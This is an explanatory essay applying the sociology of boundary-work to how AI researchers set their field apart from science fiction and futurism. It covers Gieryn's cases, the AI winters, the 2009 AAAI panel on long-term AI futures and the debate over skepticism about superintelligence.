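# How AI researchers separated their field from science fiction and futurism, and how the line moved

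## Boundary-work: how scientists mark off science from other things

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since the 1960s, some scientists have argued that such machines could surpass humans at almost every intellectual task, with very good or very bad results. For decades, many AI researchers treated this idea as science fiction or as futurism, which is writing about the long-term future of technology, usually outside the procedures of a research discipline. The line between AI research and these other kinds of writing has since moved through an expert panel in 2009, work in academic philosophy, papers in mathematics and machine learning, and public disputes since 2023.

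Sociologists of science call drawing such lines boundary-work. Thomas Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, used the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) for the way scientists attribute chosen characteristics to science to set it apart from what they present as non-science. He developed the idea through three cases outside computing: a Victorian lecturer, a dispute over phrenology and a report on military secrecy.

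### The demarcation problem

Philosophers had long asked what distinguishes science from every other intellectual activity, a question known as the demarcation problem. The best-known answer is Karl Popper's. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his answer to Vienna in 1919, where many of his friends admired Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper once described to Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience".

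It bothered Popper that any case would have fitted Adler's theory. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would look slightly displaced, and astronomers could check this by photographing them during an eclipse and again at night. If the photographs had shown no displacement, the theory would have failed.

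Karl Popper's criterion was falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. The criterion does not test whether a theory is true. Popper held that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth, and he did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) gives the standard objections to Popper's criterion that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Popper considered astrology a clear example of pseudoscience, but it makes claims that researchers have tested and refuted, so his rule would count it as scientific. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, objected that the rule accepts any crank claim that can be shown to be false. The rule can also exclude too much. Popper himself once said that natural selection was not testable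 science, though he retracted this in a 1977 lecture. Thomas Kuhn proposed puzzle-solving as the mark of science instead. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programs by whether they keep making surprising predictions that come true. Others drew up checklists of warning signs.

In 1983 Laudan argued that the search was hopeless because scientific methods are too varied for any set of necessary and sufficient conditions to cover them. He wanted people to stop using the word "pseudo-science". Philosophers have since reopened the question, though most agree that Popper's answer does not work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they agree much more about particular cases than about the general rule. This suggests that people can often recognize a pseudoscience without being able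 to say how.

Gieryn published in the same year as Laudan and started from the same failure, but he noticed that other people still drew the line in practice. School administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and left out alchemy. The National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics. Such decisions affected who received research money (American taxpayers were then putting about $1 billion a year into basic research at universities) and who could speak as an expert in court or at a government hearing. So Gieryn asked how scientists draw the line, and in particular what they tell the public science is like and which activity they contrast it with. He called that activity the contrast case.

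### John Tyndall's two descriptions of science

John Tyndall (1820–1893) followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, where he lectured on the progress of science to lay and scientific audiences. British men of science had few posts and poor facilities, and Tyndall wanted to improve both. The clergy were an obstacle because the public trusted them on questions about nature and the Church had power over education. The engineers were another. Many Britons believed that engineers had built the steam engines and telegraphs without any help from scientists, which made it harder to justify paying for research.

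Tyndall described science as empirical when he argued against the clergy. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers, and Tyndall encouraged an experiment that would make one hospital the object of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal illustrated his claim that scientists check their theories against observation, while theologians resent being asked to do the same. He added that science was useful, whereas religion gave comfort and poetry, and that scientists accepted no authority except the facts of nature.

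When Tyndall contrasted science with engineering, he reversed much of the argument he had used against the Church and said that theory set science apart. He told an audience in Glasgow in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", so they could not explain why their beer went sour. In his view, a science that stopped at facts, however useful, would not deserve the name. Usefulness had been a strong point against the Church, but he now treated asking for it as slightly vulgar, since nobody demands practical results of Homer's *Iliad*.

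Gieryn explained the switch by what Tyndall needed from each audience. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that if research led to profitable inventions, industrialists could fund it themselves and recover their money from the profits. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the political elite, had little interest in a subject promoted as a way to make money. Tyndall could answer both objections by presenting science as high culture.

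Tyndall's efforts did not always succeed. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouse lamps from 1866, but lost the argument to the engineers and resigned in protest in 1882. In the decades after his death, though, scientists established themselves throughout the educational system, and by 1914 civil research took 3.6 percent of British civil spending. It is hard to know how much Tyndall's speeches contributed to this, and Gieryn wrote only that the ideology "seems to have improved" the fortunes of science. Tyndall's type of boundary-work was expansion, in which scientists claim authority over an area that another group holds.

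### The Edinburgh phrenologists

Phrenologists, unlike most clergymen and engineers, wanted to be scientists. Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist of the late 18th century, had taught that the brain is the organ of the mind, that it contains a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty. His followers concluded that they could read a person's character from the outside of the skull. George Combe was the most vocal of them in Edinburgh. The public widely regarded him as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820, but the anatomists at the city's medical school did not.

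The critics based part of their case on evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's figures were irrelevant. Francis Jeffrey, another critic, asked why there should be an organ for the love of children and none for the love of horses, and complained that the theory was too vague to refute.

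The critics also attacked the phrenologists' religious and political ambitions. Hamilton challenged Combe to find "a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts could not judge fairly, because most of them had already expressed their contempt, and he told his audiences to examine nature for themselves. He compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose truths the experts of their day had also denied. Hamilton thought it useless to put such fine points to an ignorant public. Each side said its own procedure was more scientific.

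The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their work, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later accepted some of Gall's ideas, but they did not accept Combe. Gieryn called the aim of this kind of boundary-work monopolization. Scientists keep posts and authority for themselves by shutting out rivals who also claim to be scientific, which can more plainly be called expulsion.

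Phrenology threatened the anatomists, who studied the body's structure and left the mind to moral philosophers. Phrenologists wanted to study both. If popular audiences could decide whether a scientific claim was true, trained anatomists would lose their special standing. Phrenologists had also proposed an organ of "veneration" to explain religious feeling, at a time when scientists wanted peace with the Church.

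### The 1982 report on secrecy

By the 1980s American scientists had much of the public money and authority that Tyndall had wanted, and now they had to keep control of both. Officials in the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet military was benefiting from open American research. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a conference of optical engineers in San Diego, arguing that some of them had possible military uses and that Soviet and East European scientists would attend.

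In September, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, issued a report that distinguished producing scientific knowledge from using it. The panel argued that basic research happens mainly in universities, seeks knowledge for its own sake and yields no recipes for building hardware. It attributed the leaks instead to legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that the government should leave university research alone.

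The panel also wanted more federal money for universities, so it argued that basic research is the foundation of American technology, civil and military. Gieryn pointed out that these two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since basic knowledge can become applied knowledge over time. But the panel distinguished basic from applied science much more sharply when it discussed secrecy than when it discussed funding. He called this "protection of autonomy", meaning boundary-work that shields scientists from outside control or from blame for how others use their results.

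### Strains, interests and bad faith

Gieryn thought it too crude to conclude that Tyndall and the panel simply said whatever benefited them. Earlier sociologists had explained ideology either as a product of strain, meaning the conflicting demands that a social role makes on people, or as a weapon with which a group pursues its interests. They often treated these explanations as rivals, but Gieryn used both, each to explain something different.

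The strains are real features of scientific life. Research is both theoretical and empirical, and both pure and applied. Anyone may check a result in principle, but in practice only experts can. Since all of these descriptions are true, scientists can choose among them according to their interests. Gieryn called the available descriptions repertoires. Tyndall told one audience that science was useful and another that it was above practical use, each time picking the true description that helped his case. For this reason, Gieryn wrote, nobody can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith". Explaining the descriptions by interests alone would mean assuming that the public was very gullible and the scientists thoroughly cynical.

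Interests can explain why scientists call their work empirical and also why they call it theoretical, so the account is open to the objection Popper raised against Adler with the example of the drowning child. It fares somewhat better than Adler's theory because it does rule something out. If it is right, scientists will change how they describe their work when their opponent changes, and the new description will help them against that opponent. Tyndall is good evidence for this, since the speaker stays the same while the thing he contrasts science with changes. The Edinburgh case is weaker evidence, because each side mostly kept to one description. Three cases that a sociologist picked to illustrate an idea also cannot show how often scientists behave this way.

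### The charge of relativism

Critics most often worry that this kind of sociology is relativist. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) went on to study cases such as cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. Critics argue that without such criteria, astronomers differ from astrologers only in having won recognition as scientists. Popper had made a similar complaint about Kuhn, who used puzzle-solving as a test of science. Popper thought astrologers could pass that test, and he called it a "major disaster" to replace a rational criterion of science with a sociological one.

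Phrenology best illustrates why deciding whether a group was right takes different evidence from explaining how it came to be outside science. Even if Gieryn is right that the anatomists kept Combe out partly to protect their posts, their authority and their truce with the Church, it does not follow that anyone can read character from the bumps on a skull. Hamilton's measurements count against Combe whatever Hamilton's motives were. Nor does Combe's exclusion show that everything the phrenologists believed was false, since psychologists took over some of their ideas.

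This reply is a better defense of Gieryn's method than of everything he wrote. He ended the 1983 paper by suggesting that descriptions of science as distinctively truthful or objective may best be analyzed as ideologies. People who think science really is more reliable than its competitors will object to that, but they can still use his method, because they can study how people draw a boundary and still believe that some boundaries are in roughly the right place.

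### Superintelligence, and science fiction as a contrast case

Scholars have already applied boundary-work to computing. In *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, Tao and Varshney (2021) used it to examine whether researchers' lived experience counts as valid knowledge in machine learning. They also cited an earlier study of nanotechnology, whose founding groups first widened the definition of their field and then narrowed it. The boundary between AI research and science fiction concerns different ideas.

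Superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The term describes only the level of ability, not how such a machine would be built, what it would want or whether it would be conscious.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, so that their ability rises rapidly. The argument for it comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good's 1965 paper defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This conclusion is the weak step, because each improvement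 might be harder to find than the one before. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues took the possibility of an explosion seriously, but wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that its pace depends on whether the machines' growing ability outweighs the diminishing returns.

Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

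The singularity is a popular name for a future break that would come when machines surpass humans. Many people associate it with the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, argued that no one could use current models of reality to predict what lies beyond that point. In the same essay, originally titled *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, apparently for ordinary technical progress that keeps speeding up, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential. Vinge worked on both sides of the boundary between science and science fiction, teaching mathematics at San Diego State University and writing prize-winning science fiction.

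Good anticipated that readers might associate his argument with science fiction. At the end of his central paragraph, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints, he called it curious that people so seldom make the point outside science fiction and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Elsewhere in the paper he granted that his remarks might look fanciful to some readers but insisted that to him they were real and urgent.

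Popper's criterion does not settle whether such a claim is scientific. No observation could refute the bare prediction that somebody will one day build an ultraintelligent machine, because it has no date. The conditional claim, that such a machine would set off a rapid series of better ones, could be refuted by building one and finding that no such series followed. Nobody could run that test in 1965, but falsifiability in Popper's logical sense does not require that anyone can.

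Treating science fiction as a contrast case extends Gieryn's scheme. Clergymen, engineers and phrenologists all claimed to know or do something in the real world, and a scientist could argue that they knew it less well. Novelists do not make such claims, and fiction, unlike pseudoscience, does not pretend to be science, so calling an argument science fiction is an odd accusation. The critic may mean that the argument is false, that it is premature, or only that it resembles a film.

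People whom others had placed outside science also used the label "science fiction", to separate their own work from Hollywood stories. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote for the Singularity Institute, a small organization that aimed to reduce the dangers of an intelligence explosion. They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and described their own interest as "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) likewise separates "pulp" singularities, such as the killer robots of *The Terminator*, from scientific hypotheses about machine intelligence.

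### Telling boundary-work from ordinary disagreement

Scientists can reject a claim about superintelligence without doing boundary-work, and most scientific disagreement doesn't involve it. A workable test is whether the critic rejects the claim for its content or for the kind of person or genre it comes from. The sociologist Robert Merton included a similar distinction among the norms of science. His principle of universalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, is that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, not by the personal or social qualities of whoever makes it.

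The Edinburgh dispute over phrenology shows how the test works and where it is hard to apply. Hamilton disputed the theory's content when he measured the cerebellum, but he was asking about people when he asked which anatomist would stake his reputation on it. Since one critic could make both kinds of argument, the test sorts arguments better than it sorts critics. Jeffrey's complaint about vagueness counts as an objection to content because he showed where the theory was vague; calling it vague without saying where would not count. Another check is whether people accept the same idea from someone else. Psychologists accepted from more respectable people some of the ideas that Combe could not get a hearing for, which is fair evidence that part of the objection had been to Combe himself.

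Judging a claim by its source can be reasonable, because nobody has time to examine every claim. A reader who has seen a hundred bad predictions from one kind of author may sensibly skip the next, but is then in no position to say that it is wrong.

A study of any particular case has to establish who draws the line, which property of science they invoke, and what is at stake. An established researcher, an excluded rival and a proponent of the disputed idea may all draw it, for different ends. They may invoke evidence, rigor, expertise or practical use. The stakes may be money, posts, reputation, freedom from regulation, or blame if something goes wrong. These are the hardest to establish, because people seldom write down their motives. Even Gieryn, writing a century and a half later, said only that the Edinburgh anatomists had "perhaps" felt threatened.

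## AI researchers and futurism, from the AI winters to the 2009 AAAI panel

The founders of AI made the kind of claim that many of their successors later disowned. In the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, John McCarthy conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Herbert Simon told an audience in 1957 that some machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Nilsson (2010), who had worked in the field for fifty years, quotes both men in his history of it, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems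 are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years and calls him clearly overoptimistic.

Disappointment with AI soon led to funding cuts. In 1973 James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for the British Science Research Council, found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He approved of work that simulated the brain and psychological processes but harshly criticized robotics and language processing. The government then stopped funding AI research at most British universities.

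### The 1984 panel on a coming winter

Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow area such as medical diagnosis or geology. Large companies opened AI groups. Japan started a national project to build a new generation of computers, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a program whose goals included autonomous vehicles. In 1984 AAAI, the field's professional society in the United States, held a session at its annual convention on whether the boom would end badly. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

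Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the session, described a worst case for the next five years. The military's vehicles would not work, every startup would fail, the Japanese government would get out of computing, and funding for AI would dry up. Researchers would then rush to call their projects something other than AI. Some people already called this scenario the "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

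Roger Schank, also of Yale, used himself as an example of the problem. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He now doubted he could do it in fifty. He feared the executives who had staffed their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, because those executives would eventually complain to the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions and got nothing. He did not care what the public read in *Time* or *Newsweek*. But Schank did not want the field to become less ambitious. He thought researchers had started to expect too little, because few were still working on the hard scientific problems now that so many were building products.

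The one journalist to speak, Mitchell Waldrop of *Science*, had just come from a seminar on AI that Isaac Asimov ran for people from all walks of life. Waldrop reported that their fears were as exaggerated as their hopes. He called one of these fears the "Frankenstein Anxiety", meaning the fear of being replaced and losing their jobs, not of a machine taking over. He told the researchers that it was no use dismissing such people as neurotic. Physicists had to think about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he argued, so AI researchers should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take some kind of position.

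Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue. DARPA's budget for basic AI and the initiative that included the vehicle program fell from $47 million to $31 million between 1987 and 1989, according to figures Nilsson takes from the historian Alex Roland. Carnegie Mellon University, however, got more money for speech recognition and autonomous vehicles. Several AI companies closed. AAAI lost members until the mid-1990s, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Universities seem to have kept their AI courses and most of their AI professors, but grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs most.

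These broken promises were about useful products, not superintelligence. Researchers and their sponsors had expected such products within a few years, and the results disappointed them. Researchers could still conclude that a field suffers when its large claims fail, and the largest claims anyone made were about machines surpassing humans.

### Work under other names

McDermott's remark about renamed projects turned out to be a fair forecast. Some corporate groups kept building expert systems in the 1990s but called them "business logic". Wikipedia's *AI effect* describes researchers of the early 1990s who found they could win more funding and sell more software if they avoided the words "artificial intelligence". When successful work left the field under another name, outsiders could reasonably ask why AI itself made so little progress.

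The name "artificial intelligence" had never covered a fixed set of methods. In the 1970s and 1980s, IBM's speech recognition group got good results by training statistical models on large amounts of text, but did not regard its work as AI. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, had interested the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, but by the 1980s they had vanished from AI textbooks. Most of the people who revived them worked outside the elite AI departments and usually called the result machine learning. Minsky had helped to discredit the early networks with a 1969 book that demonstrated the limits of the simplest kind. His criticism was technical, but neural network research ended up outside the field.

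The idea of scientific progress in AI also changed. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace the change to the 1980s. Until the end of that decade, they argue, researchers and funders had approached AI as a basic science. If AI was a basic science, a researcher could defend a distant goal such as human-level intelligence, just as Tyndall had defended research with no use in sight. Such a goal was harder to defend to a sponsor who wanted a working system.

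### Respectability and human-level AI

Nilsson complained that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He reported hearing them say that critics used to call AI flossy, and that now that the field had made solid progress, it should not risk losing its good name. He thought one result was a turn away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence, and toward "weak AI", by which he meant programs that aid human thought.

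His complaint is direct testimony that some researchers worried about how ambitious work would look. But it is one man's account, and he wanted that work done, so he had reason to blame its neglect on timidity. His history of the field also gives a more ordinary explanation. During the winter, companies and agencies paid for better databases, user interfaces, computer games and word processors, and AI researchers learned to be satisfied with "adding bits of intelligence here and there". They may have followed the funding without thinking much about respectability.

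Researchers also had technical reasons for modesty. Expert systems gave foolish answers when a question fell outside their rules. McCarthy is said to have told MYCIN, a medical program, that a patient was male and had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy, and the program accepted this. No one knew how to give a computer the ordinary knowledge needed to catch the mistake. After watching such failures, a researcher could choose a smaller problem simply because it looked soluble. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, observed that nobody talked about replicating all of human intelligence any more and that the field had retreated "into specialized subproblems".

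Some of the field's most senior people remained interested in human-level AI. McCarthy continued to work on it through formal logic. In slides on the subject, he called logic the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried", and argued that evolutionary or learning methods might reach human level without anyone understanding how. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson granted that the field had moved from general problem-solvers to specialized programs, but predicted that it was about to turn back. In 2005 he proposed an "employment test" to measure progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

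Other researchers rejected the goal of human-level AI without referring to fiction or futurism. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford argued that programs already outperformed people in many areas, so human level was in some ways too modest a target. They also argued that AI had no more need to imitate people than airplanes had to imitate birds, and pointed out that there was no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it.

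A researcher could pursue human-level AI and still dismiss what Good and Vinge thought would follow from it. Nilsson expected human-level machines, probably within the century, but was more guarded about the singularity. He wrote that the idea had "provoked much derision" and that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed "rather outlandish", then left readers to judge for themselves. He also quoted Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and frequent critic of AI, who wrote in 1987 that if anyone could create artificial intelligences at all, the first successes might lead swiftly to superintelligences. Schwartz had no obvious motive to promote the field, since he doubted much of what AI researchers claimed they could do.

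### The panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and AAAI's president, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The chairs described its 25 members, themselves included, as leading AI researchers. Members included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel was to assess Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas, but neither man was a member.

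AAAI was fairly open-minded in its terms of reference, which are still on its website. It asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, to respond to concerns about losing control of them, and to sort "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. One paragraph named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, then went straight on to popular films about runaway machines and Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, so the panel received a statistician's argument and movie plots as parts of one topic.

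The members divided into three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's group was called "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but in the chairs' later report the corresponding group is called "Shorter-Term Challenges". The chairs did not explain the change, and it may mean only that the group found nearer problems easier to work on.

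After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the 25 met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar, on the California coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In their interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they wanted to match the biologists' sense of social responsibility and their short, readable report. But they noted that the biologists had faced sudden advances and had recently stopped some of their research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its scientists openly described as somewhat disappointing.

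To explain the meeting's timing, the chairs pointed to a growing number of real applications, the spread of AI tools beyond the research community, and rising interest among non-experts in radical outcomes. Some panelists thought the public felt an urgency that the experts did not, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as examples. Twenty-five years earlier, Waldrop had advised the society to get ahead of public fears, and the panel was partly a late attempt to do so.

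### The wording of the interim report

Horvitz and Selman began their account of McAllester's group with concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularized by science fiction. They wrote that the group had noticed a tendency among the public, science-fiction writers and futurists to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the opportunities and problems of real applications. They associated the utopian version of these ideas with Kurzweil and the catastrophic version with novels and films about robots. The panel was "overall skeptical" of the radical views of "futurists and science-fiction authors", and also of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control.

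With this wording, the chairs sorted ideas largely by who holds them. The only writers on the subject they named were Kurzweil and Asimov. They mentioned that the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but did not name Good or Vinge, although the terms of reference had. A newcomer could finish the report without learning that the argument came from a statistician who had worked with Turing, or that founders of AI had once predicted machines of human ability themselves. This is boundary-work, by the test of whether a critic rejects a claim for its source rather than its content, with science fiction and futurism as the contrast case.

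It is a mild example, though, because the chairs never argued that the idea was false because novelists liked it, and they were right that most people had met it in films or in Kurzweil's book. Unlike the Edinburgh anatomists in Combe's case, some panelists also recommended research on the idea, to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. The chairs added that this research would probably improve understanding of how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

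The report's recommendation about the public is harder to defend. McAllester's group suggested outreach to explain "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". Horvitz and Selman did not give that rationale, beyond remarking in the passage about Asilomar that progress had been slow. Readers therefore had little beyond the panel's authority for believing that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The plan also fits awkwardly with the call for research, because a group that still needed to define an intelligence explosion and study its likelihood was poorly placed to reassure others that it was improbable. Perhaps different members wanted different things, and the chairs recorded both. The group may also have thought an intelligence explosion unlikely under every definition they could think of, but then the report could easily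 have said so.

The chairs reported a shared sense, even among members who doubted the radical outcomes, that researchers should find better ways to work out and check what a complex program might do, so that fewer results come as a surprise. Someone who feared a loss of control could have asked for the same research. But the panel justified it without appealing to superintelligence, so a researcher could take it up and still be doing what the field regarded as science.

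The panel was willing to take a danger seriously before it had occurred. The group on shorter-term challenges discussed criminals and hostile governments who might build malicious software that learns about its victims over long periods and then secretly acts against them. The chairs knew of no such case, but they recorded agreement on investing in defenses "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel may have treated this danger differently from an intelligence explosion because malicious software already existed and each step from there was easy to picture. That is a respectable reason based on the substance of the two dangers, and the chairs could have used it to explain their doubts about an intelligence explosion.

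The rest of the report covered topics that could be discussed without mentioning futurists. The members discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, liability when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and the possible psychological effects of machines that only appear to care about people.

On July 25, 2009, a month before the interim report came out, the *New York Times* published an article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists it among the coverage of the meeting. In the interim report, the chairs attributed that worry mainly to people who were not scientists.

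### McAllester's dissent and the missing final report

McAllester had chaired the group that proposed the reassuring outreach. A reader of the interim report later wrote to ask whether anyone had made progress sharing the rationale. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." The reader published the reply with McAllester's permission.

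McAllester thought that something like an intelligence explosion was possible and he wanted one, so he did not share the fears that the report had attributed to lay people. He did not say in his reply whether it would be dangerous. Although the report described the panel's skepticism as "overall", his reply shows that at least one member seriously disagreed, on the question his own group had studied.

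Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist like the one he was building to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. When an interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, that there had been a mix of views, and that he had mixed feelings himself. The two statements are compatible, because someone can doubt that a particular program will grow into a superintelligence without ruling out that researchers will build one another way.

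Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and it seems never to have done so. A 2026 version of AAAI's page on the study links to the chairs' report, slides from a conference briefing and the *New York Times* article, but to no later document. A 2012 academic volume on the singularity reprinted the interim report. Readers who wanted the mainstream view of superintelligence thus had a few paragraphs of summary by two chairs, with no record of a vote or of who had disagreed.

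### Did researchers profess skepticism to protect the field?

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), argued in 2018 that some skepticism about superintelligence might serve a political purpose. He called skepticism "politicized" when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His model was the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. He found nothing on that scale in AI, where skeptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued in a constructive tone. But he saw "hints" that academics were playing down grand claims to protect their field's reputation and funding. GCRI's summary of his paper, titled *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, states more firmly that some researchers "appear to profess" skepticism for that purpose.

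Baum's evidence mostly concerns researchers' motive and opportunity to cast doubt on superintelligence for their profession's sake. Early predictions had failed, critics had attacked the field for them, and funders such as the British research council had withdrawn. Researchers therefore had reason to fear that talk of superintelligence would raise hopes and bring on another winter, and Baum noted that such worries persisted in 2008, when Horvitz convened the panel. Baum's one contemporary example was a 2018 essay by Peter Bentley, who derided beliefs about superintelligence and urged readers to marvel instead at the skill of the specialists who build AI. This praise does not establish that Bentley doubted superintelligence for the profession's sake.

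Nilsson's story about respectability is better evidence than anything in this list because it reports what researchers said to one another, but it concerns their choice of research topics. Researchers who avoid an ambitious project for fear of embarrassment may also sincerely believe it won't work. To show that someone only professed skepticism, we would need evidence that their public statements differed from their private views. McAllester's email and Horvitz's mixed feelings come closest, since both men were less dismissive than the summary of their panel. But committee statements often leave out disagreements among members, and McAllester allowed his dissent to be circulated, which he would be unlikely to have done if he had feared for his standing.

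The rival explanation is that researchers were skeptical because progress was slow. Baum partly accepted this, writing that the AI winter had made many computer scientists doubt superintelligence because AI had proved much harder than they expected. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave this reason for not being concerned about whether AI would be friendly. He thought that building a system anyone could call reasonably intelligent was so hard that friendliness would be relatively easy to solve. Halevy openly stated his view about which problem was harder, so others could dispute it, and he did not rely on a contrast with science fiction.

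Slow progress gave researchers good grounds for some of their skepticism. The generation within which Minsky had expected AI to be largely solved had passed, and anyone who had heard Simon or Schank had reason to discount the next confident date. But slow progress is evidence mainly about when human-level machines might arrive. Fifty years of disappointing attempts to build an ultraintelligent machine are almost no evidence against Good's claim about what one would set off. The panel put no dates on its "low likelihood", so it is unclear whether its members thought an intelligence explosion was distant or impossible, and slow progress supports only the first view.

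Both explanations can be true, since a researcher can sincerely believe that a claim is far-fetched and also be glad that colleagues say so in public because it helps with funding. Gieryn avoided alleging bad faith for a similar reason. Baum has interests too, as he directs an institute that studies global catastrophes, which would lose part of its subject if the skeptics were right. He acknowledged that his paper assumed superintelligence deserved some attention, but he took no position on whether the skeptics were mistaken.

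The two explanations make different predictions. Researchers' public skepticism should have weakened once money was plentiful if they were protecting their funding, or once systems improved if they were responding to slow progress. Baum expected the protective motive to matter less by 2018, when the field no longer had to defend its value. In 2015, Selman had given his own account of why opinion had changed. The money and the better systems arrived in the same years, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

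## The giggle factor: asteroid impacts, nanotechnology and AI

People often laugh off serious warnings about catastrophes that nobody alive has seen, because the subject sounds absurd. Researchers who study asteroid impacts call this the giggle factor. Governments eventually listened to them, but Eric Drexler, who warned about molecular nanotechnology, lost his place in a field whose name he had popularized. The giggle factor may help explain, along with slow progress and worries about funding, why AI researchers avoided the subject of superintelligence.

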